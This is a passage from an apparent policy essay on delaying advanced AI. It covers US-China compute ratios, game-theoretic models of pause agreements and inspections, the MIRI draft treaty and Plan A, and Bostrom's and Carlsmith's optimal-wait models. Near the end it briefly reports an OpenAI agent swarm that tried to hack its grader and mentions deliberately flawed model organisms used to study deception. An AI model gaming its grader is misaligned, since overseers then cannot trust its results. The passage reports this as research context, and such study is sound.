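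The American advantage is even larger in running AI. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI for businesses and the military. Parrack also suspects that pacing would not slow companies much, because accidents already delay them. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months. If he is right, pacing would have little downside partly because it would not delay AI much.

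The American compute advantage would not be large enough to offset every proposed limit. Suppose a Chinese lab had one unit of compute and spent 66 percent of it on capability research, like the uncapped company in Larsen and Dean's example. It would use 0.66 units. An American lab with 3.5 units could use only about 0.53 under their 15 percent cap. The Chinese lab would do more research and could also copy the American lab's results, so a strict cap would probably shrink the American lead.

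Satellite images support the claim that China is short of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centers. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's compute at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. One site can't establish a national ratio, but production figures also suggest a shortage. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

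China is much less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data center capacity for all uses in the United States and more than 24 in China. The nine-to-one ratio therefore depends heavily on China being unable to buy or make enough advanced chips.

Parrack considers three objections to his argument, one of which is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies remained divided. But with a nine-to-one American lead in AI compute, any American company with more than a ninth of its country's total would still have more than all of China.

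A more serious objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Smuggled parts would help China less. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The United States can therefore sustain a longer slowdown if it doesn't sell China its best chips.

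Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States can speed up again if China is about to take the lead. That works only if officials notice in time and companies can restart quickly. With a lead of a few months, misjudging the timing by a few months would be enough to lose it.

### How long an agreement could hold

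If China agreed to stop too, the United States would have to worry about a secret rival instead of an open one. Gan models how long two countries would find such an agreement worth keeping. In the model, both stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. But compute doubles every six months, and because extra chips bring diminishing returns, each country's research capacity doubles only every year.

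A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause begins at the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but with four times the research capacity. It needs 12 months to catch the waiting leader if it cheats at once, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Quadrupling research capacity only cuts the catch-up time by about half because, in the model, extra chips don't speed up copying. The catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own program.

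Gan assigns invented payoffs to each country:

| What the two countries do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of development. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause and 40 percent if both race.

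A cheater caught in time ends up in a race and gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of being caught in time, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p. Keeping the pause gives 2.5, which is the better payoff once p exceeds about 32 percent. Inspectors therefore need at least that chance of catching a cheater before it overtakes the leader. The less time a cheater needs to overtake the leader, the more intensive and expensive the inspections must be to maintain that chance.

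Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, the difference between pausing and racing. At Gan's assumed price, that buys a 32 percent chance only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, when both countries would rather race than pay. The result depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
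|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The agreement also makes both do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never worth starting |

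No evidence supports these particular payoffs, so the 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. At the point where cheating stops being worthwhile, 68 percent of cheaters would still succeed, which might not reassure a government that feared losing everything. The payoffs also treat being overtaken as decisive. But in the model's main scenario, a follower that cheated from the start and overtook the leader would still not reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI first, because it would have nobody to copy once it was ahead.

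The payoffs are also based on a lower risk than the rest of Gan's paper, which puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 percent. A leader that believed this figure would rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable. With these higher risks, the agreement is worth keeping only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

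The shrinking response time depends less on these choices. It shrinks because compute grows while capability stays the same, so the two countries could prevent this by freezing their stock of chips as well.

### Plan A and the MIRI draft

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and software progress stops soon afterward. AI continues to improve as countries add chips, and it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035. Development then pauses for five years.

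The project calls a complete halt Plan S. MIRI's agreement, which Scher and colleagues drafted, is close to that. It would stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, and keep it stopped for as long as alignment required.

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Software progress, then all capability gains from 2035 | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence |
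| What it allows | More chips, and training in audited data centers | Existing AI, small training runs and specialized systems such as self-driving cars |
| How countries check | Declared compute, chip counts, data center audits and open research | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centers, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers |
| What happens to a violator | Rivals destroy its data centers | Sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt the project |
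| When it ends | 2040 in the scenario | When alignment methods have proved themselves over years, possibly decades |

MIRI's draft sets strict limits. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

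The draft restricts research because a limit on training alone would become less effective over time. Each year, developers have needed only about a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of capability. After five years at that rate, they could reach it with about 1/243 of the original compute, and eventually ordinary computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which makes it practical to monitor them.

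Those limits were designed for the AI of 2025. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI could do much of the research itself, an agreement would also have to control how people run existing models, which would require more invasive inspections. METR's estimate that AI has already greatly accelerated Anthropic's research suggests that an agreement signed in 2027 might need such controls from the start.

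Both plans begin with the United States and China, but both would have to expand to other countries. Scher and colleagues think that without worldwide enforcement, developers elsewhere would catch up with the two countries, probably within a couple of years. They also admit that a secret project might continue despite any inspection system. Leaders might then have to weigh the danger of that project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

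*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A leaves out the politics, because it explains how governments would monitor compute but gives them no procedures for making decisions together. This gap is serious because a disputed inspection under the plan could end with one country destroying another's data centers.

### Progress after a pause

An overhang can cancel a short delay. Suppose AI is two years from the capability threshold and developers pause for six months. If the chips they gather during the pause let them finish in 18 months after resuming, they still reach the threshold in two years, so T_C does not change.

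After a longer pause, developers can't make up all the lost time. If the threshold was one year away and they paused for three, T_C would come at least two years late, even if they reached it the day after the pause ended. But in that case people would lose the year in which they could have watched AI improve and reacted to problems. A long pause followed by a sudden jump could therefore delay the deadline and still leave the world in more danger when it came.

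Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast an intelligence explosion could be if the Plan A agreement broke down. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

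Algorithms would also accumulate during a delay. Under the agreement, companies would publish their new algorithms, and an international body would ban those it judged too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the banned algorithms at once.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the agreement. Someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly cause extinction would see little added risk in a faster one. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the extra chips could create the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent.

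The AI Futures Project's solution is to let the United States and China destroy each other's compute. The United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted permission from China. China would put its data centers in Canada on the same terms. If either country cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the cheater's data centers.

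Forethought doubts that a government would attack another country's data centers to stop it from cheating on a delay. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, but enforcing a delay this way requires one country to attack, knowing that it will lose its own data centers in return. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. A government that hesitated for a few days could be too late, and the cheater might already have copied its best model to a safe place.

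Forethought leans toward the reverse, at least at first, which is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, whereas nobody would want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of data centers already built. A chip freeze would also stop response times from shrinking in Gan's model. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and improving AI through software may make its reasoning harder for people to follow. Forethought isn't sure which arrangement is safer.

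Leicht objects more generally that a country may end a pause in a worse position than it began. It might have lost its lead and exhausted its voters' patience without learning how to align AI systems, while rivals bought chips. This is a good argument against a pause with no plan for using the time. It is weaker against a pause that includes safety research and better security, because those gains would outlast it.

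Plan A would change the balance of power even if everyone obeyed it. The United States' share of the world's compute would fall from about 80 percent before the agreement to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from about 8 percent to 20 percent. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much closer to winning the race. In Gan's model, each country also has less time to respond to cheating as a follower's compute approaches the leader's.

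### What the United States and China have agreed

Terms that attract one government may repel the other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably find unacceptable. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. By Gan's numbers, the follower also has less reason to cooperate if the leader expects 55 percent of the control after a race instead of half, and the agreement is then worth keeping for only 10.8 months instead of 18.9.

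China's public response to Amodei's September essay fits this pattern. In it, he called for a slowdown and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he wanted to keep the American lead over China.

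Despite its criticism, Beijing was willing to discuss limits. Later that month at the White House, President Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But the two leaders agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

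The leaders of the United States and China met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition of it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China.

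The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterward that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). If they kept to the agreement, they could not follow one of Forethought's suggestions for Plan A, that AI systems bomb a cheater's data centers without waiting for human approval.

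By early December 2026, the two governments had announced no limit on training runs, research or chips, so their talks had not yet delayed T_C. But MIRI proposes reaching its full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A working safety channel could be one of those measures.

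## How the argument changes when the date can be moved

What the deadline argument implies depends on how far people can delay T_C. Estimates of the delay range from two or three days for one company's late training run to ten years in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The argument would change most if governments could forbid everyone from crossing the capability threshold until people knew how to align the systems beyond it.

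### Closing the gap from both sides

Suppose alignment needs 10 units of research, researchers finish 1 unit a year, and AI will reach the capability threshold in 6 years. T_A is then 10 years away, which is four years too late. Alignment comes in time if

units per year × (6 + years of delay) ≥ 10

If T_C is fixed, researchers have to raise their output to about 1.67 units a year. If governments can delay T_C by four years, researchers can carry on at their present rate. A two-year delay is also enough if researchers speed up to 1.25 units a year.

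| Delay to T_C | Research needed per year | Increase over the present rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 units | 67% |
| 1 year | 1.43 units | 43% |
| 2 years | 1.25 units | 25% |
| 3 years | 1.11 units | 11% |
| 4 years | 1 unit | None |

The first year of delay helps most. It cuts the necessary increase from 67 to 43 percent, while the fourth year cuts it only from 11 percent to zero. A government that delayed AI by just one year would make the researchers' task much easier, though they would still have a deadline.

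How to divide effort between speeding up research and slowing down AI depends on what we would have to give up for each. In the example, a 10 percent rise in research output adds 0.6 units by T_C, as much as a delay of about seven months. Each approach also makes the other more valuable. If researchers work 25 percent faster, a year of delay yields 1.25 units instead of 1, so being able to move T_C is no reason to abandon alignment research.

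Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three abilities that people need to develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

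Someone who thinks T_C is fixed has little reason to invest in anything except safety progress. If T_C can move, capability restraint matters too. So does risk evaluation, because a government that can't tell how close AI is to the threshold won't know when to use its power to stop AI development.

### The time needed to arrange a delay

The problem is still urgent when the date can be moved, because people have to arrange the delay before AI reaches the threshold. Suppose an agreement halves the speed of capability progress. If it takes effect at the end of year 2, the remaining four years of capability work take eight, and T_C comes in year 10, just in time. If it takes effect at the end of year 4, the remaining two years of work take four, and T_C comes in year 8, which is too early. If the agreement also takes three years to negotiate, governments would have needed to start a year ago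 for it to take effect by the end of year 2.

A complete halt could begin as late as the day before AI crossed the threshold. But governments could start one that late only if they recognized the threshold in time and already had the laws, inspectors and records of who owns which chips. Carlsmith calls this preparation "building the brakes". He thinks the case for it is especially strong, because a government can prepare to stop AI without yet deciding to.

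In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a similar case with an economic model in which people learn about a dangerous technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo favor a speed limit that changes as people learn more, since it works well whatever the developer prefers and however the developer learns.

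Koh and Sanguanmoo also show how a delay can come too soon. They judge in hindsight that the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, which many public figures signed, was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers learned a great deal by building them.

### A rule instead of a date

If governments could enforce a rule that nobody crosses the capability threshold until people have solved alignment, the deadline would disappear. In the toy example, AI would arrive four years late if alignment needed 10 units of research and 14 years late if it needed 20. Slow research would no longer cause a catastrophe, but it would make people wait longer for whatever good advanced AI can do.

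Gan makes the same contrast between two kinds of regulation. A rule that fixes how a company divides its compute also fixes when AI reaches each milestone but leaves the risk uncertain, while a ceiling on risk limits the danger but leaves the date uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling that delays AI by 12 months would delay it by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

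A government worried about rivals might promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. Gan works out when it could keep both promises. In the scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling if nobody did any safety research. Researchers would have to halve that risk almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its compute into safety, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay, so the government could keep both promises on those assumptions. But if a month of safety research achieved less than about 57% of what Gan assumes, no policy could keep both, and the government would have to accept more danger or a longer delay.

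### The optimal wait

A simple model shows how long people should wait if they can choose the date freely. Let p(t) be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if developers launch it after t years. Safety research lowers that chance steadily:

p(t) = p₀e^(−rt)

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is how fast research lowers the risk. Let m be the yearly chance that some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, strikes during the wait. The chance of surviving the wait and then launching safely is

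V(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as V is still rising. Its rate of change is

V′(t) = e^(−mt) × [r·p(t) − m(1 − p(t))]

The term r·p is how much another year of research would lower the risk of launching. The term m(1 − p) is the chance that another disaster during that year would destroy a future that would otherwise have gone well. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, which gives

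p = m/(m + r)

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m + r)/m]

Suppose the risk of launching today is 50 percent, r is 0.2 (so the risk falls by about 18 percent of its value each year) and m is 0.01. People should then launch when the risk has fallen to 4.8 percent, after about 11.8 years. If m is 0.025, they should launch at a risk of 11 percent, after about 7.5 years.

The table shows what happens with m at 0.01 if people launch earlier or later than that.

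| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance of another disaster first | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 years | 18.4% | 4.9% | 77.6% |
| 11.8 years | 4.8% | 11.1% | 84.7% |
| 19.6 years | 1% | 17.8% | 81.4% |
| 31.1 years | 0.1% | 26.7% | 73.2% |

If people can't arrange the ideal delay, waiting five years still gets them about four-fifths of its benefit. But waiting until they are nearly certain that AI is safe leaves them worse off than launching it at a risk of 4.8 percent. Some advocates of restraint would lift it only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus. Carlsmith thinks such high standards could be a mistake if people face other existential risks in the meantime. A rule that forbids AI "until alignment is solved" therefore needs a threshold for acceptable risk, and the best threshold is above zero.

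The model is highly simplified. It assumes that research lowers the risk at a constant rate, that the other dangers never change, and that nobody launches before the chosen date. It treats the danger from AI as over once a launch has gone well. It also gives a good outcome in 12 years the same value as a good outcome today, so people who die of ordinary illness in the meantime count only if m includes them. Finally, it assumes that nobody learns anything during the wait, but people who discovered that the risk of launching today was 5 percent instead of 50 would want to launch after about three months.

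### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks how long people should delay superintelligence, a question his 2015 talk did not ask. He considers only the interests of people alive now, a standpoint philosophers call person-affecting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

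His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, that would rise to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

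This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure applies only when the alternative is never launching, and people who can wait should demand a much lower risk. Bostrom's next model allows waiting, and its formula is almost the same as the one above. Here m is 0.025, because a person with 40 years left has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. With r at 0.2, life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to about 11 percent, which would take about 11 years starting from 97 percent.

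Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch. When progress is fast, AI soon becomes safe enough. When it is slow, waiting lowers the risk only a little while people keep dying of other causes. In the simple model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and a yearly death rate (m) of 0.025, the best wait depends on r, the rate at which research lowers the risk. It is zero if r is 0.01, about nine years if r is 0.1, and less than two years if r is 2. Long waits make sense for existing people only when the starting risk is very high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. In most of Bostrom's other cases, the best delay is less than ten years.

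The length of the wait also depends on other assumptions. It gets longer if people care less about the distant future, because the centuries of extra life count for less. It usually gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. It also differs between people, because someone old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy young person probably will. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch.

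How long to wait also depends on how much people dislike risk. Bostrom's version of risk aversion lengthens the wait only moderately. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a much larger effect when the benefit of AI is faster economic growth. A planner acting for society with low risk aversion accepts a substantial chance of extinction in exchange for that growth, but a more risk-averse planner accepts almost none, because a person's gain from more wealth then has a limit. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, adds that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy would grow without advanced AI, since people who wait then give up less.

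### When to pause

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety research always proceeds at the same rate. He divides the future into the time before developers can build AGI and the time between building it and deploying it widely. In one version he treats the arrival date of AGI as fixed, because he thinks technical difficulty and competition make it hard to change much. Developers can still choose how long to pause before deployment.

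He expects the first weeks or months of that pause to be the most productive, because researchers could study the real system and use its abilities in their work. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year, then slow as they ran out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts from a few months to a few years. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do best to follow what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building it sooner and pausing afterward.

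During such a pause, AI has already crossed the capability threshold and the dangerous system exists, so people are safe only if the developer can contain it and prevent anyone from stealing it. The developer also needs to trust the system enough to use it for safety research. A company acting alone would also have only a few months before it lost its lead.

Gan's model gives less support for pausing late. If companies pause for 12 months as soon as they have an Automated Coder and move their research compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start lowers it further. A later pause is better if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete. The best pause then starts after about nine months and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate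 pause.

Starting a little too early therefore does little harm in this model, while starting too late can be disastrous. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A pause that begins in roughly the last month increases the risk, because companies would be keeping a very dangerous AI in use and little danger would remain for new research to prevent. But even Gan's earliest pause begins once an AI has automated software engineering, which is late by the standards of people who want to stop now.

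Choosing a date in advance may be the wrong approach. In another of Bostrom's models, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing. This policy depends on the accuracy of the tests, which in his model can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. It also fails if the people in charge ignore the results.

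### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's choice to consider only existing people provoked the sharpest objections. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Kulveit pointed out that existing people also want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and that counting years of life leaves this out. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He also argued that governments spend far more on people alive today than on future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

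Counting future generations changes the answer because an ordinary death is a much smaller loss to humanity's future than to the person who dies. The main threat to that future is a disaster that humanity never recovers from, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of one at about 0.1 percent, not counting AI. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, from this point of view, very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

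Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's figure of 2.5 percent a year for ordinary deaths is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 percent. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. The current rate is below 2.5 percent because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. For a delay of a few years, 0.75 percent is the better estimate of the share of people who would die each year. Over several decades, the yearly rate among people alive today would rise as they aged.

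The table uses the simple model with a starting risk of 50 percent to show how much these numbers matter.

| How fast research lowers the risk (r) | Wait if m is 2.5% (Bostrom) | Wait if m is 0.75% (Carlsmith, ordinary deaths) | Wait if m is 0.1% (Carlsmith, existential risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 15 years | 170 years |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 20 years | 39 years |
| 0.2 | 7.5 years | 13 years | 23 years |
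| 1 | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |

If safety research is fast, people with very different values can agree on a delay of a few years. If it is very slow, someone who cares only about existing people may want to launch at once, while someone who cares about all future generations may want to wait more than a century. Better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement, because it would be a moral one.

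Carlsmith's conclusion is more cautious than the right-hand column suggests. He thinks that, with ideal coordination, a delay of at least a few years would be justified, and possibly many more. He estimates that another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for years, though maybe not for decades.

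*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a rougher test: delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other existential threats combined, and to raise it otherwise. This test can mislead because the size of the risk from AI doesn't show how fast that risk is falling. If AI had a 50 percent chance of causing extinction and research could not reduce it, a delay would only expose people to other threats for longer before they faced the same risk from AI.

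### The cost of waiting can change too

How much people lose by waiting also depends on human decisions. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Existing people would then lose less from a 50-year delay than they now would from a ten-year delay, and most of them could expect to outlive the delay. Better defenses against pandemics would make waiting less harmful for future generations as well. Carlsmith suggests using AI that falls short of superintelligence to reduce such dangers during a slowdown.

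Waiting could also become more dangerous, because AI below the capability threshold may help more people make biological weapons, and defenses may not improve fast enough to compensate. This complicates Bostrom's advice to hurry toward AGI and pause there, since the world would already be more dangerous when the pause began. Carlsmith treats this danger as a reason to pause earlier, if people are going to pause at all.

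Customers also lose services while a company works on safety. In one of the policies Gan examines, a company spends seven and a half months using all its compute for safety research. It then develops AI at the usual speed while still putting 40 percent of its compute into safety. Customers lose about half the value of its services over two years, but only 4.1 percent over five years, because normal service resumes once the AI is finished. In return, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Gan does not estimate what that reduction is worth, but few people would object to losing 4.1 percent of five years' services for it.

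### The case for and against restraint

Carlsmith's case for restraint starts from the possibility that alignment will need more time than developers would otherwise have. He argues that people who reject restraint even in that case are in effect planning to die. AI systems may do most of the alignment research, but they will also need time to do it.

He also thinks governments have less reason to race than people often assume. Suppose a country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60 percent chance if its rival does, and a 10 percent chance if neither rushes. If the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, so the country may well prefer to hold back too, like the two companies in the earlier example that both put the risk at 10 percent.

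Carlsmith's doubts are mostly about restraint between countries. Within a country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods, approve or reject its next model, and keep the secrets from its competitors, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building any. No equally neutral body exists to do this between the United States and China. If inspectors from both countries had to approve each new American model, American officials would expect the methods to reach China at once. Carlsmith calls stopping development red-lighting and approving the next step green-lighting, and thinks green-lighting is much harder internationally.

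A rule that forbids advanced AI until people have solved alignment has a serious problem, because somebody has to decide when they have. Governments could agree to stop all development and settle that question later. Carlsmith considers this risky because he doubts that a ban could hold for decades while algorithms keep improving, and if it ended, governments might suddenly need an approval process they had never set up. Bostrom worries instead that a pause meant to be short might never end, because each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer.

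Restraint could also give a few people too much power. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might abuse that strength, especially if it also ran the only project allowed to continue. This side effect worries Carlsmith most. He also worries that democracies might slow down and lose their lead to authoritarian states, which could then use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. He thinks some safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss that danger. He still supports serious efforts at restraint, including international ones, but rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up alignment research and work only on a ban.

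Fear of losing to a rival also affects how much risk a government will accept. If leaders see a 5 percent chance each year that a rival will defeat them, and count defeat as a total loss, they will use 0.05 for m. With r at 0.2, the simple model then predicts that they will launch when the risk of catastrophe falls to 20 percent. If m included only Carlsmith's 0.1 percent chance of a permanent disaster, the right threshold would be about 0.5 percent. Better safety research would not remove this difference, and might lead the government to launch earlier by bringing the risk down to 20 percent sooner. An agreement that made the government less afraid of its rival would give it a reason to wait longer.

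## Whether extra time would make AI safer

How long people should wait depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk. If research lowers it very little, moving T_C from 2028 to 2030 mostly postpones the same catastrophe by two years. The case for delay therefore depends on alignment research advancing while capabilities development is held back. Research could stall because nobody pays for it or because researchers run out of things to study. It could also continue for years without making the dangerous systems much safer.

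### Research that needs capable models

Much alignment research is experimental, and researchers can't learn much about detecting deception from a model that is too weak to deceive anyone. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests that the best time to slow down may be when developers are close to the capabilities that worry them. Researchers can then build model organisms, which are AI systems they deliberately give a dangerous flaw in order to study it. AI can also do more of the alignment research by then.

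*The Checklist*, an older essay from inside an AI company, treats staying close to the frontier as perhaps the company's top priority, subject to demanding safety constraints. It argues that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. That belief is convenient for a company that sells frontier models, but a safety team limited to studying obsolete models would learn less.

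Other work takes time but can begin without a better model. Theorists can study what it would mean for a very capable system to accept correction. Engineers can make it harder to steal a model's weights. The AI Futures Project wants governments to vet auditors and decide what access those auditors will have before any slowdown begins. It also wants engineers to start building hardware that could verify compliance with an international agreement.

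Some of the theoretical work may be very slow. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. Hiring more researchers or running more copies of an AI researcher would not shorten such work much, though an AI that thought faster might. If alignment does need that much serial research, a pause might have to last ten years or more.

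The timing of a delay matters. Suppose, for example, that alignment needs four years of theory, which can start now, and two years of experiments on models that will arrive in a year. AI will reach the capability threshold a year after those models arrive. Without a delay, theorists have two of the four years they need, and experimenters have one of the two they need.

A two-year pause that starts today gives the theorists enough time. It doesn't help the experimenters, because the models they need arrive two years later and they still have only one year to work with them before the threshold. If the same pause starts in a year, when those models exist, the theorists still get their four years and the experimenters get three. The later pause is better in this example, provided that the models are safe to keep and the pause happens.

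### A year or two, or many years

Amodei used to reject slowing down for much the same reason. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment.

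The OpenAI swarm that tried to hack its grader supports part of this argument, since nobody could have studied such behavior in a model from 2023. But the comparison with bacteria applies only to experiments. Governments that had spent 2023 training inspectors and writing laws would be better prepared now, however weak the models were then. The comparison could also count against Amodei's present view, because by 2029 the models of 2026 may look like bacteria too, and much of what researchers learned from them may no longer apply.

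Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, because he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He says this view takes into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, though he calls those plans nebulous.

These two claims are compatible as stated. Someone who thinks two years of research would cut the risk from 40 to 15 percent can agree with Amodei that this is a large reduction and with Lifland that 15 percent is not very small. The real disagreement appears in Amodei's November essay, where he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and seldom mentions international coordination. Lifland takes Amodei to mean that a domestic slowdown would be enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone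 does their job.

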